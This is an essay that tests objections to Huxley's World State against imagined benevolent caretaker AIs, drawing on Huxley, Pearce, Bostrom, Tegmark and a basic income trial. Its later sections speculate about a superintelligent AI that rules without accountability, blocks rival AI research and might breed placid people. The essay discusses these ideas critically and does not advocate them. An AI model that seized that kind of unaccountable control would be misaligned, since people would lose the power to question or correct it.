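# Benevolent AI caretakers and Huxley's objections to the World State

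## Huxley's World State and the objections to it

A caretaker AI is an artificial intelligence, far more capable than humans, that manages people's lives for the sake of their wellbeing. No such system exists, but several writers have imagined one. The physicist Max Tegmark described two in *Life 3.0* (2017). His "benevolent dictator" is openly in charge and keeps people safe and entertained under strict rules. His "protector god" stays hidden and looks after people so discreetly that many of them doubt it exists. In "Friendship is Optimal" (2012), a novella published online under the pen name Iceman, an AI that runs a *My Little Pony* game persuades people to upload their minds into it and then satisfies their values there. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), asks what people would live for in a "solved world", his term for a society at technological maturity in which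 no practical task needs human effort.

The best-known case against a society managed for happiness is Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932). It describes a World State, a global government that breeds, conditions and drugs its citizens to keep them stable and happy. The book is a satire, and Huxley gave the World State many features to dislike, including social ranks, electric shocks, bad films and a drug for every bad mood. A reader who recoils from the World State may be reacting to any one of these, and a caretaker AI might share only a few of them. So it helps to know in detail what the World State does and what its critics in the novel object to.

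### How the World State works

The story takes place in A.F. 632 ("After Ford"), counted from the first Model T. Ten World Controllers govern about two billion people under the motto "Community, Identity, Stability".

Nobody in this society gives birth. Technicians fertilise eggs in test tubes and grow the embryos in bottles, which travel along a conveyor for 267 days until workers "decant" the babies. Every embryo belongs to one of five castes, which from top to bottom are Alpha, Beta, Gamma, Delta and Epsilon. Each Alpha or Beta grows from its own egg. For the three lower castes, the technicians use what Huxley calls Bokanovsky's Process. They X-ray the egg, chill it and dose it with alcohol, which checks its normal growth and makes it bud. Each bud becomes a complete person. A single egg can produce up to ninety-six identical twins, enough to staff a small factory, and seventy-two is a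 good average.

The technicians also damage the lower castes on purpose. They slow the pump that feeds an embryo so that it gets less oxygen, and the lower the caste, the less it gets. The shortage affects the brain before the skeleton, which suits the planners because they think an Epsilon does not need human intelligence. Other treatments fit the embryo to a job. Future tropical workers pass through cold tunnels where hard X-rays make them uncomfortable, and come out with a horror of cold. Future rocket engineers get more nourishment when they are upside down. The Director of the London Hatchery explains to a group of students that the secret of happiness and virtue is "liking what you've got to do".

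Conditioning continues in the nursery, where nurses set out picture books and bowls of roses for eight-month-old Delta babies, let them crawl up and start playing, and then sound sirens and electrify the floor. After two hundred repetitions, the children will hate books and flowers for life. The State wants them to avoid books because reading might undo their conditioning, and flowers because a love of nature costs nothing and "keeps no factories busy".

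Older children learn in their sleep from loudspeakers under the pillow. Early attempts to teach facts this way failed. A boy could recite a whole sentence about the Nile in the morning but could not name the longest river in Africa. The State therefore uses sleep-teaching only for moral attitudes, which it wants children to hold without understanding them. One lesson for Beta children, on how glad they are to be Betas, plays 120 times a night, three nights a week, for thirty months.

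Adults have soma, a drug that produces euphoria and pleasant hallucinations and leaves no headache. Half a gramme serves for a half-holiday and two grammes for something like a trip to the East. Adults are also expected to have many sexual partners, in keeping with the sleep-taught slogan "Every one belongs to every one else." In the third chapter, a friend scolds Lenina Crowne, a young Beta, for seeing only one man for four months. Bernard Marx, an Alpha psychologist, has a bad reputation partly because he spends time alone. Regular Solidarity Services put groups through singing and dancing. Farrell (2023), in *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness*, picks out one such scene, in which the dancers drum on each other's buttocks to a nursery rhyme.

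By the government's own account, the World State replaced something worse. Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe, says the Nine Years' War, fought with anthrax bombs and gas, left people to choose between world control and destruction. The new rulers began with force. They made everyone consume a fixed amount each year, and when people resisted, the rulers machine-gunned eight hundred "Simple Lifers" and gassed two thousand readers at the British Museum. Mond tells the students that the rulers then realized force didn't work and turned to the slower but surer methods of conditioning, sleep-teaching and growing embryos in bottles. They also closed the museums, blew up monuments and suppressed every book published before A.F. 150. People who still turn out too individual to fit in live on remote islands with others like them.

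### Mond and John

John, known as the Savage, is the son of a World State woman stranded on a reservation in New Mexico. He grew up there among people who never accepted him and got his education from Shakespeare. Bernard brings him and his mother to London, where she dies drugged with soma. John then tries to stop a crowd of Deltas from collecting their soma ration and throws the tablets out of a window. Helmholtz Watson, a gifted writer of slogans who is tired of having nothing to write about, joins the fight that follows. The police take both men and a terrified Bernard to Mond.

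Chapter 16 of *Brave New World* opens in Mond's study. John says that he does not like civilisation, though he grants that the music in the air is nice, and Mond answers with a line from *The Tempest*. John had thought that nobody in England knew the play. Almost nobody does, because the State bans it, but Mond makes the laws and so can break them. He says the play is banned because it is old and beautiful, and he wants people to be attracted to new things.

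John then suggests that someone write a new play like *Othello*. Mond thinks this is impossible because tragedies require social instability, just as cars require steel. His citizens get what they want, "never want what they can't get", and have no parents, wives or lovers to feel strongly about.

John insists that *Othello* is still better than the feelies, films whose audiences feel the kisses as well as see them. "Of course it is," says Mond, but the State gave up high art for stability. He claims only that the feelies give people a lot of agreeable sensations. Helmholtz, who works in the same business, sides with John and calls the work idiotic. From here on, Mond argues that the World State made a good trade. He adds that contentment looks squalid next to tragedy because it has none of the glamour of a fight against misfortune.

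John, horrified by the twins, asks why the World State doesn't make everybody an Alpha Double Plus, since its bottles can produce any kind of person. Mond laughs and says that the Controllers do not wish to have their throats cut. Someone has to do Epsilon work, he explains, and an Alpha who had to do it would go mad or start smashing things. An Epsilon makes no sacrifice, because his conditioning has fixed the course of his life. Even after decanting, he lives inside an invisible bottle of early fixations. Mond adds that each of us "goes through life inside a bottle", and that an Alpha's is merely enormous. In support, he cites an all-Alpha colony on Cyprus that ended in civil war and an experiment with a four-hour working day in Ireland that led to unrest and heavier use of soma.

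Mond's remark about bottles implies that the Epsilon has no special grievance, since nobody chooses the upbringing that forms him. This is partly right, but the World State limits Epsilons deliberately. An office decides how many the economy needs, and a mechanic reduces the oxygen their embryos receive. Everyone has limits, but that doesn't excuse someone who sets another person's limits low for his own convenience.

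The World State sacrifices science as well as art. Mond compares what remains of science to a cookery book that nobody may question or add to without permission from the head cook, a position he now holds. As a young physicist he secretly did some real research, and his superiors made him choose between an island, where he could have continued it, and a seat on the Controllers' Council. He chose the seat but sometimes regrets giving up science, and he calls happiness a hard master, "particularly other people's happiness".

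Bernard collapses and begs when he hears the word "island", and Mond has three men carry him off and put him to sleep with soma vapour. Mond thinks Bernard is foolish, since exile is really a reward and the islands hold the most interesting people in the world. He is glad there are so many islands, because without them he supposes he would have to put the dissidents in the lethal chamber. Helmholtz chooses the Falklands because he thinks he will write better in bad weather.

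In chapter 17, Mond and John talk alone, mostly about God. Mond keeps a Bible and other religious books locked in his safe. He reads aloud from Cardinal Newman and the French philosopher Maine de Biran, who both thought that people turn to God as youth and good fortune leave them. Mond agrees, but concludes that people in the World State don't need religion to make up for these losses, because the State keeps them young and prosperous until they die. He thinks that a God quite probably exists, but that in the modern world he shows himself "as an absence". John says it is natural to believe in God when you are alone at night, thinking about death. Mond replies that people believe whatever they have been conditioned to believe, and that the State makes them hate solitude and ensures they hardly ever have any.

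John draws his best argument from *King Lear*, where the dying Edmund agrees that the gods are just and turn people's vices against them. Today, Mond says, Edmund would be sitting in an armchair with his arm round a girl, quite unpunished. John asks whether the man in the armchair has been punished just as heavily by being degraded. "Degrade him from what position?" asks Mond. He says the man is a perfect citizen by the State's standard, and that you cannot play one game by the rules of another. John answers, quoting *Troilus and Cressida*, that a thing can be precious in itself and not only because someone prizes it. Mond replies only that this is going rather far.

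Farrell accepts Mond's view that Mond and the Savage understand each other perfectly but start from different values, so their debate ends in a standoff. That seems broadly correct, but Mond does not always judge by the State's standard of comfort and stability. A chapter earlier he agreed that *Othello* is better than the feelies. By the State's standard it is worse, since it disturbs people and the feelies please them, so he must have been using another standard. He could reply that he meant better as art, and that better art does not make for better lives. His regret for the science is harder to explain if comfort and stability are all that matter.

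John then argues that God gives people a reason for self-denial, courage and everything heroic. Mond calls heroism a symptom of political inefficiency, because it arises only from wars and divided loyalties, and he has got rid of both. He says patience and good temper used to require years of hard moral training, but now people need only two or three tablets of soma, which he calls "Christianity without tears". John replies that the tears are necessary. He tells a story from the pueblo about young men who had to hoe a girl's garden all morning while magic flies bit them. Only the one who could stand it got to marry her. Mond points out that civilised countries have no hoeing and no flies. John says that "nothing costs enough here" and complains that Mond's people have abolished misfortune instead of bearing it or fighting it.

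John asks whether there is something in living dangerously. Mond agrees that there is a great deal in it, and says that is why everyone must take the Violent Passion Surrogate once a month. The treatment floods the body with adrenalin and has all the tonic effects of murdering Desdemona "without any of the inconveniences". John says that he likes the inconveniences. Mond treats danger as something the glands need at intervals, but John wants to face a risk of actually losing something.

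In the last and most famous exchange, John says he wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin rather than comfort. Mond replies that John is claiming the right to be unhappy, and John agrees. Mond adds that this right also brings old age, syphilis, cancer, hunger, lice, fear of tomorrow, typhoid and unspeakable pain. After a long silence John says, "I claim them all." Mond shrugs and tells him he is welcome to them.

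John concedes more than he needs to. He asked for poetry and freedom, and Mond's list consists mostly of diseases and want. The two of them ought to be arguing about whether people can have poetry and freedom without disease and want. Mond did argue that tragedy needs instability, and that a society with dull work needs people dull enough to do it, but he never argued that Shakespeare's plays depend on disease. John might have answered that a government able to abolish typhoid could do so and still let people read the plays.

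### Five objections

The two chapters combine several complaints about the World State. This report separates them into five, according to what the World State would have to change to meet each one. Huxley never drew up such a list himself.

- The stunting objection: the rulers deliberately make people less capable than they could have been, and sort them into ranks. John raises it when he asks why everyone is not an Alpha.
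- The implanted-desire objection: people are content only because those who rule them installed or adjusted their wants. The Director and Mond supply most of the evidence for it, usually as a boast.
- The lost-goods objection: people give up art, science, religion and deep attachment for comfort. Most of chapter 16 and the first half of chapter 17 belong here.
- The no-cost objection: nothing people do is difficult, risky or needed, so they achieve nothing. The hoeing story and the quarrel over the Violent Passion Surrogate are about this.
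- The unaccountable-rule objection: people live under a power they cannot question, refuse or remove.

Stunting and implanted desire are easy to confuse because the State uses the same equipment for both, and Mond's remark about bottles covers both. The Alphas help to separate them, because the State conditions Alphas like everyone else but doesn't starve their embryos of oxygen. A World State made up entirely of Alphas would have answered the stunting objection but not the implanted-desire objection. The lost-goods objection can likewise be answered without answering the missing-costs objection. A theatre could put on *Othello* every night for people who had never risked anything, though Mond doubts that they would understand it.

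John says little about unaccountable rule. He wants freedom, and he tried to free the Deltas from their soma, but he never asks who chose the Controllers or how they could be removed. The novel shows the problem through Mond, who breaks the laws he makes, decides what physicists may study and has a weeping man sedated because the noise is inconvenient. After the debate, Mond refuses to let John join his friends on the islands because he wants to continue the experiment. Mond is courteous and intelligent throughout, but this gives no one any more power to challenge him.

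How serious the objections are depends partly on what makes a life good for the person living it. Philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of theory. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. According to desire theories, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. According to objective-list theories, some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them.

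A hedonist has little to say against the World State, at least if Mond is right that the lower castes are happy. He admits that they are happier than the upper castes, whose members include the discontented Bernard and Helmholtz. The State also does well on a desire theory, because it shapes people's wants to match what it can supply. A desire theorist who dislikes this result has to explain why manufactured wants should count for less, when all wants have causes. The objective-list theorist can object most directly. John takes this view when he speaks of things that are precious in themselves, while Mond argues from pleasure and satisfied desire. The unaccountable-rule objection may not be about wellbeing. Someone could grant that an Epsilon's life goes well on all three theories and still deny that anyone had the right to arrange it for him.

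### What Huxley thought later

Huxley came to think that he had set up the debate badly. In a 1946 foreword, he wrote that the story's most serious defect was that it gives John, the Savage, only two alternatives, an insane life in Utopia or life in an Indian village, which Huxley thought more human in some ways but hardly less strange in others. He also conceded that, for dramatic effect, John often speaks more rationally than his upbringing would warrant. John grew up with a religion that was "half fertility cult and half Penitente ferocity", and even knowing Shakespeare would not really account for the way he talks. At the end of the novel, John retreats to the country and whips himself. Sightseers come to watch, the scene turns into an orgy, and he hangs himself. The best lines against the World State thus belong to a character Huxley did not find entirely believable, and they have to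 be judged on their own merits.

Huxley added that if he were rewriting the book, he would include a third option, a community of exiles with a decentralised economy and co-operative politics, where science and technology serve people instead of people being adapted to them. Its members would put the greatest happiness second to what he called man's Final End, a mystical knowledge of the divine. Farrell thinks the impasse in the 1932 novel does more justice to the issues than any practical solution Huxley could have offered. That may be true of the book as literature, but Huxley's 1946 complaint looks sound as an argument, because a choice between soma and self-torture leaves out nearly every society anyone would want to live in.

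Farrell also shows how much of the World State Huxley was ready to accept. In essays from the same years, Huxley favoured eugenics, the selective breeding of human beings, so long as it improved the species, and he thought that dictatorship and scientific propaganda might be the only way to save civilisation from anarchy. He cared about who would be in control. A "humanist" ruler would want everyone to be of the best quality and would let nobody's talents go to waste, while an "economist" ruler, the kind behind the World State, would want the greatest number of customers with the fewest tastes. On this evidence, Huxley in 1932 objected strongly to the stunting of people and the lost goods, but minded unaccountable rule rather less than most readers would now.

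Huxley's later objections centred on freedom. In *Brave New World Revisited*, a book of essays on how far his predictions were coming true, Huxley (1958) lists "servitude made acceptable by regular doses of chemically induced happiness" among the features of the World State. The novel's 1946 foreword had already described a population of slaves who need no coercion because they love their servitude. The later book adds a comparison with George Orwell's *1984* and a reason for expecting the gentler tyranny to win. Huxley argued that punishment stops unwanted behaviour only for a time, while rewarding wanted behaviour and quietly managing people's surroundings and feelings works better in the long run. Orwell's rulers govern by fear, whereas punishment in the World State is rare and usually mild. Huxley counted this as part of how the control works, and it means that someone who judged regimes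 by their cruelty would not recognise this one as bad.

In his last novel, *Island*, Huxley (1962) described a society on the imaginary island of Pala that he approved of, even though it has a fair amount in common with the World State. A Scottish doctor and an enlightened Raja designed it more than a century before the story begins. The similarities stand out in the summary in NYU's medical humanities database, which mentions children "carefully conditioned from infancy", jobs assigned by physique and temperament, hypnosis, eugenics and a drug that everyone uses, the moksha-medicine.

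The arrangements differ in their purpose and in who runs them. The people of Pala aim to become "fully human beings" by realising their potentialities, according to *Fully Human Being* (2019), an article on the novel's religious ideas, whereas the Hatchery deliberately limits most people's potentialities. According to the passages in *Quotations from Aldous Huxley's Island*, children belong to clubs of fifteen to twenty-five couples, run by their members rather than the government, and can move in with another household whenever their own becomes unbearable. One islander says that they have always adapted their economy to human beings and not the other way round. The islanders meditate every day and take the moksha-medicine only on special occasions. Adolescents go through a dangerous mountain climb before they first take the drug, whereas Mond would have offered them an injection in place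 of real danger. Erowid, a library of information on psychoactive substances, reproduces the island doctor's account of the climb.

Huxley was therefore not attacking designed contentment alone, or the use of a drug to produce it. Pala is still open to some objections. Its founders' successors shape children's wants from the cradle. If that is acceptable because it makes people more capable and more aware, then the implanted-desire objection must be restated to depend on which wants the rulers instil and for what purpose. Pala also has a hereditary ruler. In the closing pages the young heir, who grew up abroad and wants oil money and modern goods, brings in a neighbouring dictator's army, and the islanders, who have no army, cannot refuse him.

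## Castes, dull work, art and science when machines do the work

Mond tells his visitors that happiness "has got to be paid for", and he is frank about the price. Over the course of chapter 16 of *Brave New World* he gives his reasons for charging it, though never in order. Put together, they come to something like this:

1. An industrial society needs a great deal of dull labour.
2. Capable people will not do dull labour peacefully.
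3. Inventions could abolish much of the labour, but people with too much leisure become restless.
4. Most people must therefore grow up dull enough to enjoy dull work.
5. Scientific discoveries upset any settled arrangement, so the rulers have to hold science back.
6. Great art, and tragedy above all, draws on instability and strong attachments, which a stable society cannot allow.

The claims about labour and leisure make up the case for the castes, and Mond uses the claims about science and art to excuse the lost goods. The case for the castes fails under a caretaker AI, but not for the obvious reason that the AI could presumably run every farm and factory without human help.

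### Cyprus, Ireland and the shelved inventions

Mond's evidence about capable people comes from an experiment on Cyprus. In A.F. 473 the Controllers cleared the island of its inhabitants and settled 22,000 specially prepared Alphas there. The Controllers gave the colonists all the farming and industrial equipment and left them to manage their own affairs. The colonists neglected the land, went on strike in all the factories and ignored the laws. They all schemed, either to get out of a spell of low-grade work or to keep a better job. Within six years they had a civil war. When 19,000 had died, the survivors unanimously asked the Controllers to take over again.

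Huxley invented the Cyprus experiment, so it isn't evidence about real people, nor is it very good evidence within the novel. Mond has just said that an "Alpha-conditioned" man would go mad doing an Epsilon's job, so the Controllers had raised all 22,000 colonists to find such work unbearable. They took people prepared for the top of a hierarchy, removed the rest of the hierarchy and then blamed intelligence for the result. A fairer trial would have used clever people who had grown up expecting to do their share of the chores.

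David Pearce is a British philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering. In "Brave New World? A Defence of Paradise-Engineering", an essay on his site HedWeb, he also points out that nobody explains why an Alpha could not do menial work happily on soma, when Mond has a drug for every other discontent. Pearce thinks, as most modern readers would, that our descendants will probably automate the drudgery, because "that's what robots are for". In another passage of the essay, which circulates separately as *Consumerist*, he calls Huxley's picture of factory mass production backward-looking and quaint.

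Mond, however, says that the Inventions Office already has thousands of plans for labour-saving processes, which he refuses to use. It would be technically simple to cut lower-caste hours to three or four a day. The State could also synthesise all its food, but it keeps a third of the population on the land because growing food there takes longer. So the claim that society needs dull labour is false in A.F. 632, and Mond knows it. Scott Peller, in an essay in *Huxley's Brave New World* (Izzo and Kirkpatrick, 2008), stresses that millions still do tedious, repetitive jobs so that the upper castes can enjoy their pleasures. Mond would disagree, because he thinks the work exists for the sake of the people who do it.

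So better machines alone cannot refute Mond, since he could have had them at any time. His case for the castes depends on his claim about leisure, and his only evidence for that claim is what happened in Ireland. The Controllers put the whole island on a four-hour day more than a century and a half before the story. The normal working day in Mond's time is seven and a half hours, and he says the Irish gained three and a half hours of leisure. They became restless and took much more soma, apparently to escape the extra free time.

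The World State trains lower-caste babies to hate books and flowers, discourages everyone from being alone and has abolished families. That leaves people only games, feelies, sex and soma to fill any extra leisure, and they already had those every evening after work. Mond doesn't say how the State was raising children at the time of the experiment, but if it was doing anything like this, the result is unsurprising. His argument is also circular. He breeds people who cannot use leisure because there is dull work to be done, and he keeps the dull work because those people cannot use leisure, so if he stopped doing either he would have no reason to do the other.

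### What people do with free time

Mond could still be right that leisure is bad for people who have had no conditioning. Researchers have some evidence on this, but none of it comes from a society without work.

The largest recent experiment is connected with AI through Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI. In 2016 he wrote that he wanted to fund a study of what people do when they receive free cash. According to CBS News, he wondered whether they would play video games or create new things, and whether they would be happy and fulfilled. He thought technology might eliminate traditional jobs and make some kind of basic income necessary. OpenAI later supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million that participants received, through an organisation called OpenResearch, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*.

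*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, a working paper by Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024, revised September 2025), reports the results of a trial that gave 1,000 people on low incomes in two American states $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month, and participants were assigned to the groups at random. They were between 21 and 40 years old, and their households had earned about $29,900 on average in 2019, so the larger payment raised household income by roughly 40 per cent. Pathways to Work, a US government database, lists 58 per cent of them as employed and 57 per cent as parents. The researchers combined surveys and official earnings records with time diaries, which participants filled in on a phone app for one random weekday and one random weekend day each month.

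People who got the larger sum worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. Recipients' labour market participation was 3.9 percentage points lower. (An earlier version of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* gave 2.0 points.) They spent most of the time they gained on leisure, and Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Recipients became more interested in starting businesses but did not start more of them. There were hints that the younger ones pursued more education. Recipients reported greater wellbeing than the control group in the first year, but the difference disappeared in the second and third years.

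Mond says that shorter hours would make workers no happier, which fits the last two years of the trial fairly well. He also says that they would become restless and unhappy, but the trial shows no sign of this. The recipients ended up about as content as the control group, with somewhat more free time. Altman might have been disappointed that they did not use it to create new things, but watching an extra hour of television is not a sign of civil unrest.

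The trial is still a weak test of a society without work. The Irish workers gained more leisure in a day than the average participant took in a week. The participants also chose how much to cut back, and they had good reason to keep their jobs because they knew the money would stop after three years. The trial changed both their income and their free time, so some of the first year's improvement may have come from paying off bills.

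Lottery winners are useful here because a large prize doesn't run out on a fixed date. Vivalt and colleagues compare their results with a 2017 study of Swedish winners by Cesarini and colleagues and with two other studies. They think their recipients reduced work somewhat more than the Swedish winners did, and less than the winners in a 2023 study by Golosov and colleagues. In general, people who come into money seem to work a little less. The comparison is rough because lottery players may be richer and fonder of risk than most people. Still, if leisure were an affliction, as Mond's theory holds, winners should avoid it, but they choose more of it.

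Job loss seems to support Mond much more. People who lose their jobs usually become less satisfied with their lives, and the lost income does not seem to explain all of it. But besides the work itself, they lose standing among people who still have jobs, and often contact with colleagues and confidence about the future. In Mond's Ireland, and in a society where machines do everything, nobody would be out of work while others had jobs. Retired people may be a better comparison. They have far more leisure than the Irish got, everyone around them regards this as normal, and many of them enjoy it.

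This evidence doesn't prove that people would flourish without work. Whether people can fill their free time is an easier question than whether their lives have enough point when nobody needs their efforts, but it is the one that matters for Mond's argument. He claims that leisure is so cruel that limiting people's brains is kinder than letting them have it, and he would need far stronger evidence than this to justify that claim.

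### Stunted people with no work to do

A caretaker AI with good robots would therefore have no economic use for Epsilons. This is partly why some defenders of human enhancement think their opponents have misread the novel. In the early 2000s Leon Kass, an American bioethicist, cited the novel as a warning about where technical mastery of human nature leads. He predicted "drug-induced contentment", debased taste and souls without longings, and said that man in his moment of triumph would become "a contented cow".

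Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, agrees with Kass that the citizens are undignified, but he denies that they have been enhanced. They have normal physiques and lifespans, and their intellectual, emotional and moral faculties are worse than ours. Most have some degree of engineered mental disability, and nearly everyone else is conditioned not to want independence or initiative. Bostrom reads the novel as being about people using technology to "deliberately cripple moral and intellectual capacities", whereas he and other transhumanists want people to be free to extend their abilities and their healthy lives. He concludes that the way to avoid a World State is to protect each person's choice about such technologies from would-be controllers. *On Human Dignity*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, draws the same moral from the book, that we should guard against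 tyranny and not against technological progress.

Bostrom's description is accurate, and it refutes the idea that any use of biotechnology on human beings leads to Epsilons. But it doesn't show that a benevolent ruler would never want them, because Mond has a second argument for the castes that has nothing to do with factories. When John asks whether people are happy "below the water line", meaning in the lower eight-ninths of the population, Mond answers that they are happier than those above it. He points to Helmholtz as an example of a man whose intelligence makes him less happy. Simple people have simple wants, which are easy to satisfy. An AI that aimed only at contentment might therefore prefer a population of cheerful Epsilons to one of Helmholtzes, even if machines did all the factory work.

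Such an AI would have gentler methods than the Hatchery. Huxley's technicians take an embryo that could have become an ordinary person and starve it of oxygen, so they harm a particular individual. An AI could choose, from many possible embryos, the ones likely to grow up placid. No individual would be made worse off, because a different choice would have produced somebody else. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and it makes the wrong harder to describe. Still, anyone who thinks that understanding and achievement are good for people will think this is a bad way to choose.

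The philosopher Hans Jonas worried that people who redesign their descendants will hold them in bondage. Bostrom replied that enhanced people would have the means to undo the changes if they preferred to be less intelligent or less healthy. That is plausible for enhancement but false for stunting, because an Epsilon cannot decide to become an Alpha and can hardly work out what he is missing. So if a caretaker AI is unsure which kind of life is better, it has a reason to leave people more capable, since capable people can correct its mistakes about them.

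The stunting objection thus does not apply to a caretaker AI that cares about what people can do and understand, because the AI would gain nothing by limiting them. It still applies fully to an AI that cares only about how content people are. Automation removes the worst excuse for the castes, that someone must do the dull work, but such an AI could still use the hedonist's excuse that stunted people are more content.

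### Dangerous science

Mond gives two reasons for keeping science "chained and muzzled", and only one of them depends on labour. He says that every discovery threatens stability, and his examples are inventions that would put people out of work. If machines already do the work, a new machine puts nobody out of a job, and this reason mostly disappears. His other reason is the Nine Years' War, after which the rulers began to control research. An AI caretaker would have to take this reason seriously, because some knowledge makes it easy to kill a great many people, and abundant food and leisure do not change that.

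In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark imagined an AI, the Gatekeeper, that acts on this reason alone. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) describes it as a superintelligence with the goal of preventing anyone from building another, while interfering as little as possible. Helper robots with slightly less than human intelligence are everywhere, so presumably nobody has to do an Epsilon's job, but Conn adds that technological progress is "forever stymied".

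The Gatekeeper is not a caretaker, because it doesn't try to make anyone's life go well. But a caretaker AI would have the same motive to block rivals, since one with other goals could undo everything it had arranged. It would in effect forbid people to repeat the research that produced it. Bostrom wrote in his 2005 paper that anyone who wanted to launch a supposedly friendly superintelligence should first have to make a strong case that this was safer than the alternative. A caretaker already in power could apply the same test to everyone who came afterwards, and would probably reject them all.

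How much science people would lose depends on how broad the ban has to be. Mond permits work only on "the most immediate problems of the moment" and discourages everything else. A ban on building superintelligence would in principle leave people free to study beetles, galaxies or the causes of the First World War, but research on computing and the brain might come too close to the forbidden subject. This is perhaps why progress halts under a minimal goal in Tegmark's scenario. Bostrom points out that a society can regulate biological weapons strictly and still encourage the medical uses of the same biology, and people already do something like this. So the danger argument justifies closing some areas of research, but it doesn't justify Mond's suppression of physics.

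Citizens of the World State also do not know that science is restricted, and believe that they live in a scientific society. When Mond says that science is dangerous, Helmholtz is astonished, because he has always heard that science is everything. Bernard recalls that the lesson came three times a week between the ages of thirteen and seventeen. A caretaker AI could tell people which research it forbids and why. They would still have to trust its judgement about what was dangerous, and this openness would not make its rule accountable to them.

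### Rivalry and tragedy

The Cyprus colonists quarrelled about who should do the dull work and who should have the best positions. Machines would end only the first quarrel. However rich a society becomes, only one person can be its best violinist, and two people in love with the same man cannot both marry him.

Pearce accepts this. In a piece on the same site, he says that nobody could satisfy the preferences of jealous rivals in love, or of fanatical supporters of both Manchester United and Manchester City. His solution is to raise everyone's normal level of happiness, so that even the losers have a wonderful time. He also expects that people who could not become depressed would be harder for an elite to rule. His theory, set out elsewhere on HedWeb, is that low mood helps keep subordinates submissive, as it did among our hunter-gatherer ancestors. He thinks Huxley got this backwards by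 making soma a tool of the Controllers.

Pearce may be right about drugs that make people confident, which might weaken a hierarchy. But drugs that make people placid would strengthen it, which is how Mond uses soma. Either way, rivalry for status is a poor reason for castes. In Cyprus, a man who lost the contest for a good job had to spend his days in a factory or a field, so he had good reason to use unfair means to win. If the loser still goes home to a comfortable house, he may be bitter for years, but he has much less reason to start a war.

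Rivalry also matters to Mond's argument that tragedy needs social instability. *Othello*, the play he and John argue about, begins with Iago's anger that Othello has promoted another man over him and ends with Othello killing his wife out of jealousy. Much of it would make sense in a society where robots did all the work, as long as people there still had careers of some kind, married and could not bear to lose one another.

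People in the World State don't marry and hardly mind losing anyone, which makes *Othello* unintelligible to them far more than stability does. Mond's reason for abolishing such ties is partly economic. He says happiness "keeps the wheels steadily turning", and truth and beauty can't. A heartbroken worker may miss his shift, which threatens Mond's economy. An automated economy would keep running whether or not anyone was heartbroken, so a caretaker AI could let people have families and passions without risking the food supply. Some people would be heartbroken as a result, so an AI that could not tolerate any unhappiness would have to forbid these ties.

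Mond says he keeps the play from people because it would attract them to old things and because they couldn't understand it. These reasons are hard to reconcile, since he would have little need to ban a play that nobody could understand. The ban suggests that he expects some people would like Shakespeare, as he does, if they had the chance.

It is less certain whether people in a comfortable society would write anything as good. Helmholtz, who chose the Falklands for their bad weather, thinks that discomfort helps. Pearce, in a passage that circulates separately as *Philistine*, doubts that artistic genius needs inner torment, and adds that what counts as great art depends on what moves its audience. That is a fair reason not to assume that the future will share Huxley's taste. But it also weakens Pearce's case, because *King Lear* might not move an audience that had never lost anything.

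The lost-goods objection is weaker against a caretaker AI than against Mond. The World State bans old books, keeps its Bibles in a safe and forbids physics. A society supported by machines would not need to ban books or lock up Bibles, and would have only a limited need to restrict physics. People might still choose to stop reading and praying because the entertainment was better, as some do now. That would be a loss if art and religion are good for us, but nobody would have forced them to stop, and anyone who still cared about these things could continue.

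### Soma and the feelies

Mond's citizens also get pleasure in exchange for art, but most readers find it rather unappealing. Pearce's essay is the best-known attempt to explain why their reaction tells us so little about engineered happiness in general. He says Huxley gave his supposedly ideal society the features most likely to alienate his readers. It has no depth of feeling, no artistic creativity and no exchange of ideas, and it never changes. Its citizens are not even very happy. The State gives them electric shocks as babies, Bernard is miserable, Helmholtz is frustrated, and everyone needs soma to get through the day.

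He is equally unimpressed by the drug. Soma is "a very one-dimensional euphoriant", closer to a tranquilliser or an opiate without the hangover than to anything that might improve a life. It gives users no insights or sympathy for others. Lenina takes half a gramme to avoid hearing a boring lecture. John's mother, Linda, needs more and more, up to twenty grammes a day, and dies of it. Worse, soma makes people comfortable with their lack of freedom and more open to propaganda.

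Pearce argues that a better drug could do the reverse. Ordinary stimulants can already increase alertness and willpower, so feeling good need not make people dull or docile. He also thinks that a stronger response to rewards would make people enjoy a wider range of activities, so a very happy society would be more varied and inventive than ours. Above all, he wants drugs and gene therapies that help people live up to their own ideals, so that someone who keeps failing to be as kind as he wishes could become kinder. Huxley could have written about a drug of that kind, but he chose soma because he wanted to warn people off. In the passage titled *False Happiness*, Pearce argues that no one is entitled to judge every drug-based civilisation by one fictional model.

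This is logically right. The World State's happiness is shallow because Huxley made it shallow, not because all engineered happiness must be. The philosopher Mark Walker, who also defends drugs for happiness, argues similarly in *What is Living and What is Dead in Brave New World* (2013) that anyone who uses the novel against such drugs must first factor out things like the alcohol in the bottles and the indoctrination. Pearce is much less convincing about what would replace soma. He promises people who are "a cross between Jesus and Einstein" and describes states of mind that nobody has ever had. Showing that Huxley chose an unfair example doesn't prove that a better kind of happiness exists, or that a government or an AI would choose it over the shallow kind.

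The feelies have the same weakness as soma, because they give the audience the sensation of a kiss without anyone to kiss. A caretaker AI could make much better films than Mond's, with good plots and good jokes. The problem with them, if any, would be that people might want the sensation instead of a real kiss.

### Moods cut loose from their causes

That worry does not depend on how crude soma is. The best statement of it is in *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report on using medical technology to do more than cure disease, published by the President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass chaired. Its chapter on mood drugs is more careful than his remark about cows. The chapter accepts that antidepressants greatly benefit people who are ill, but raises concerns about drugs that make people feel happy when they have nothing to be happy about.

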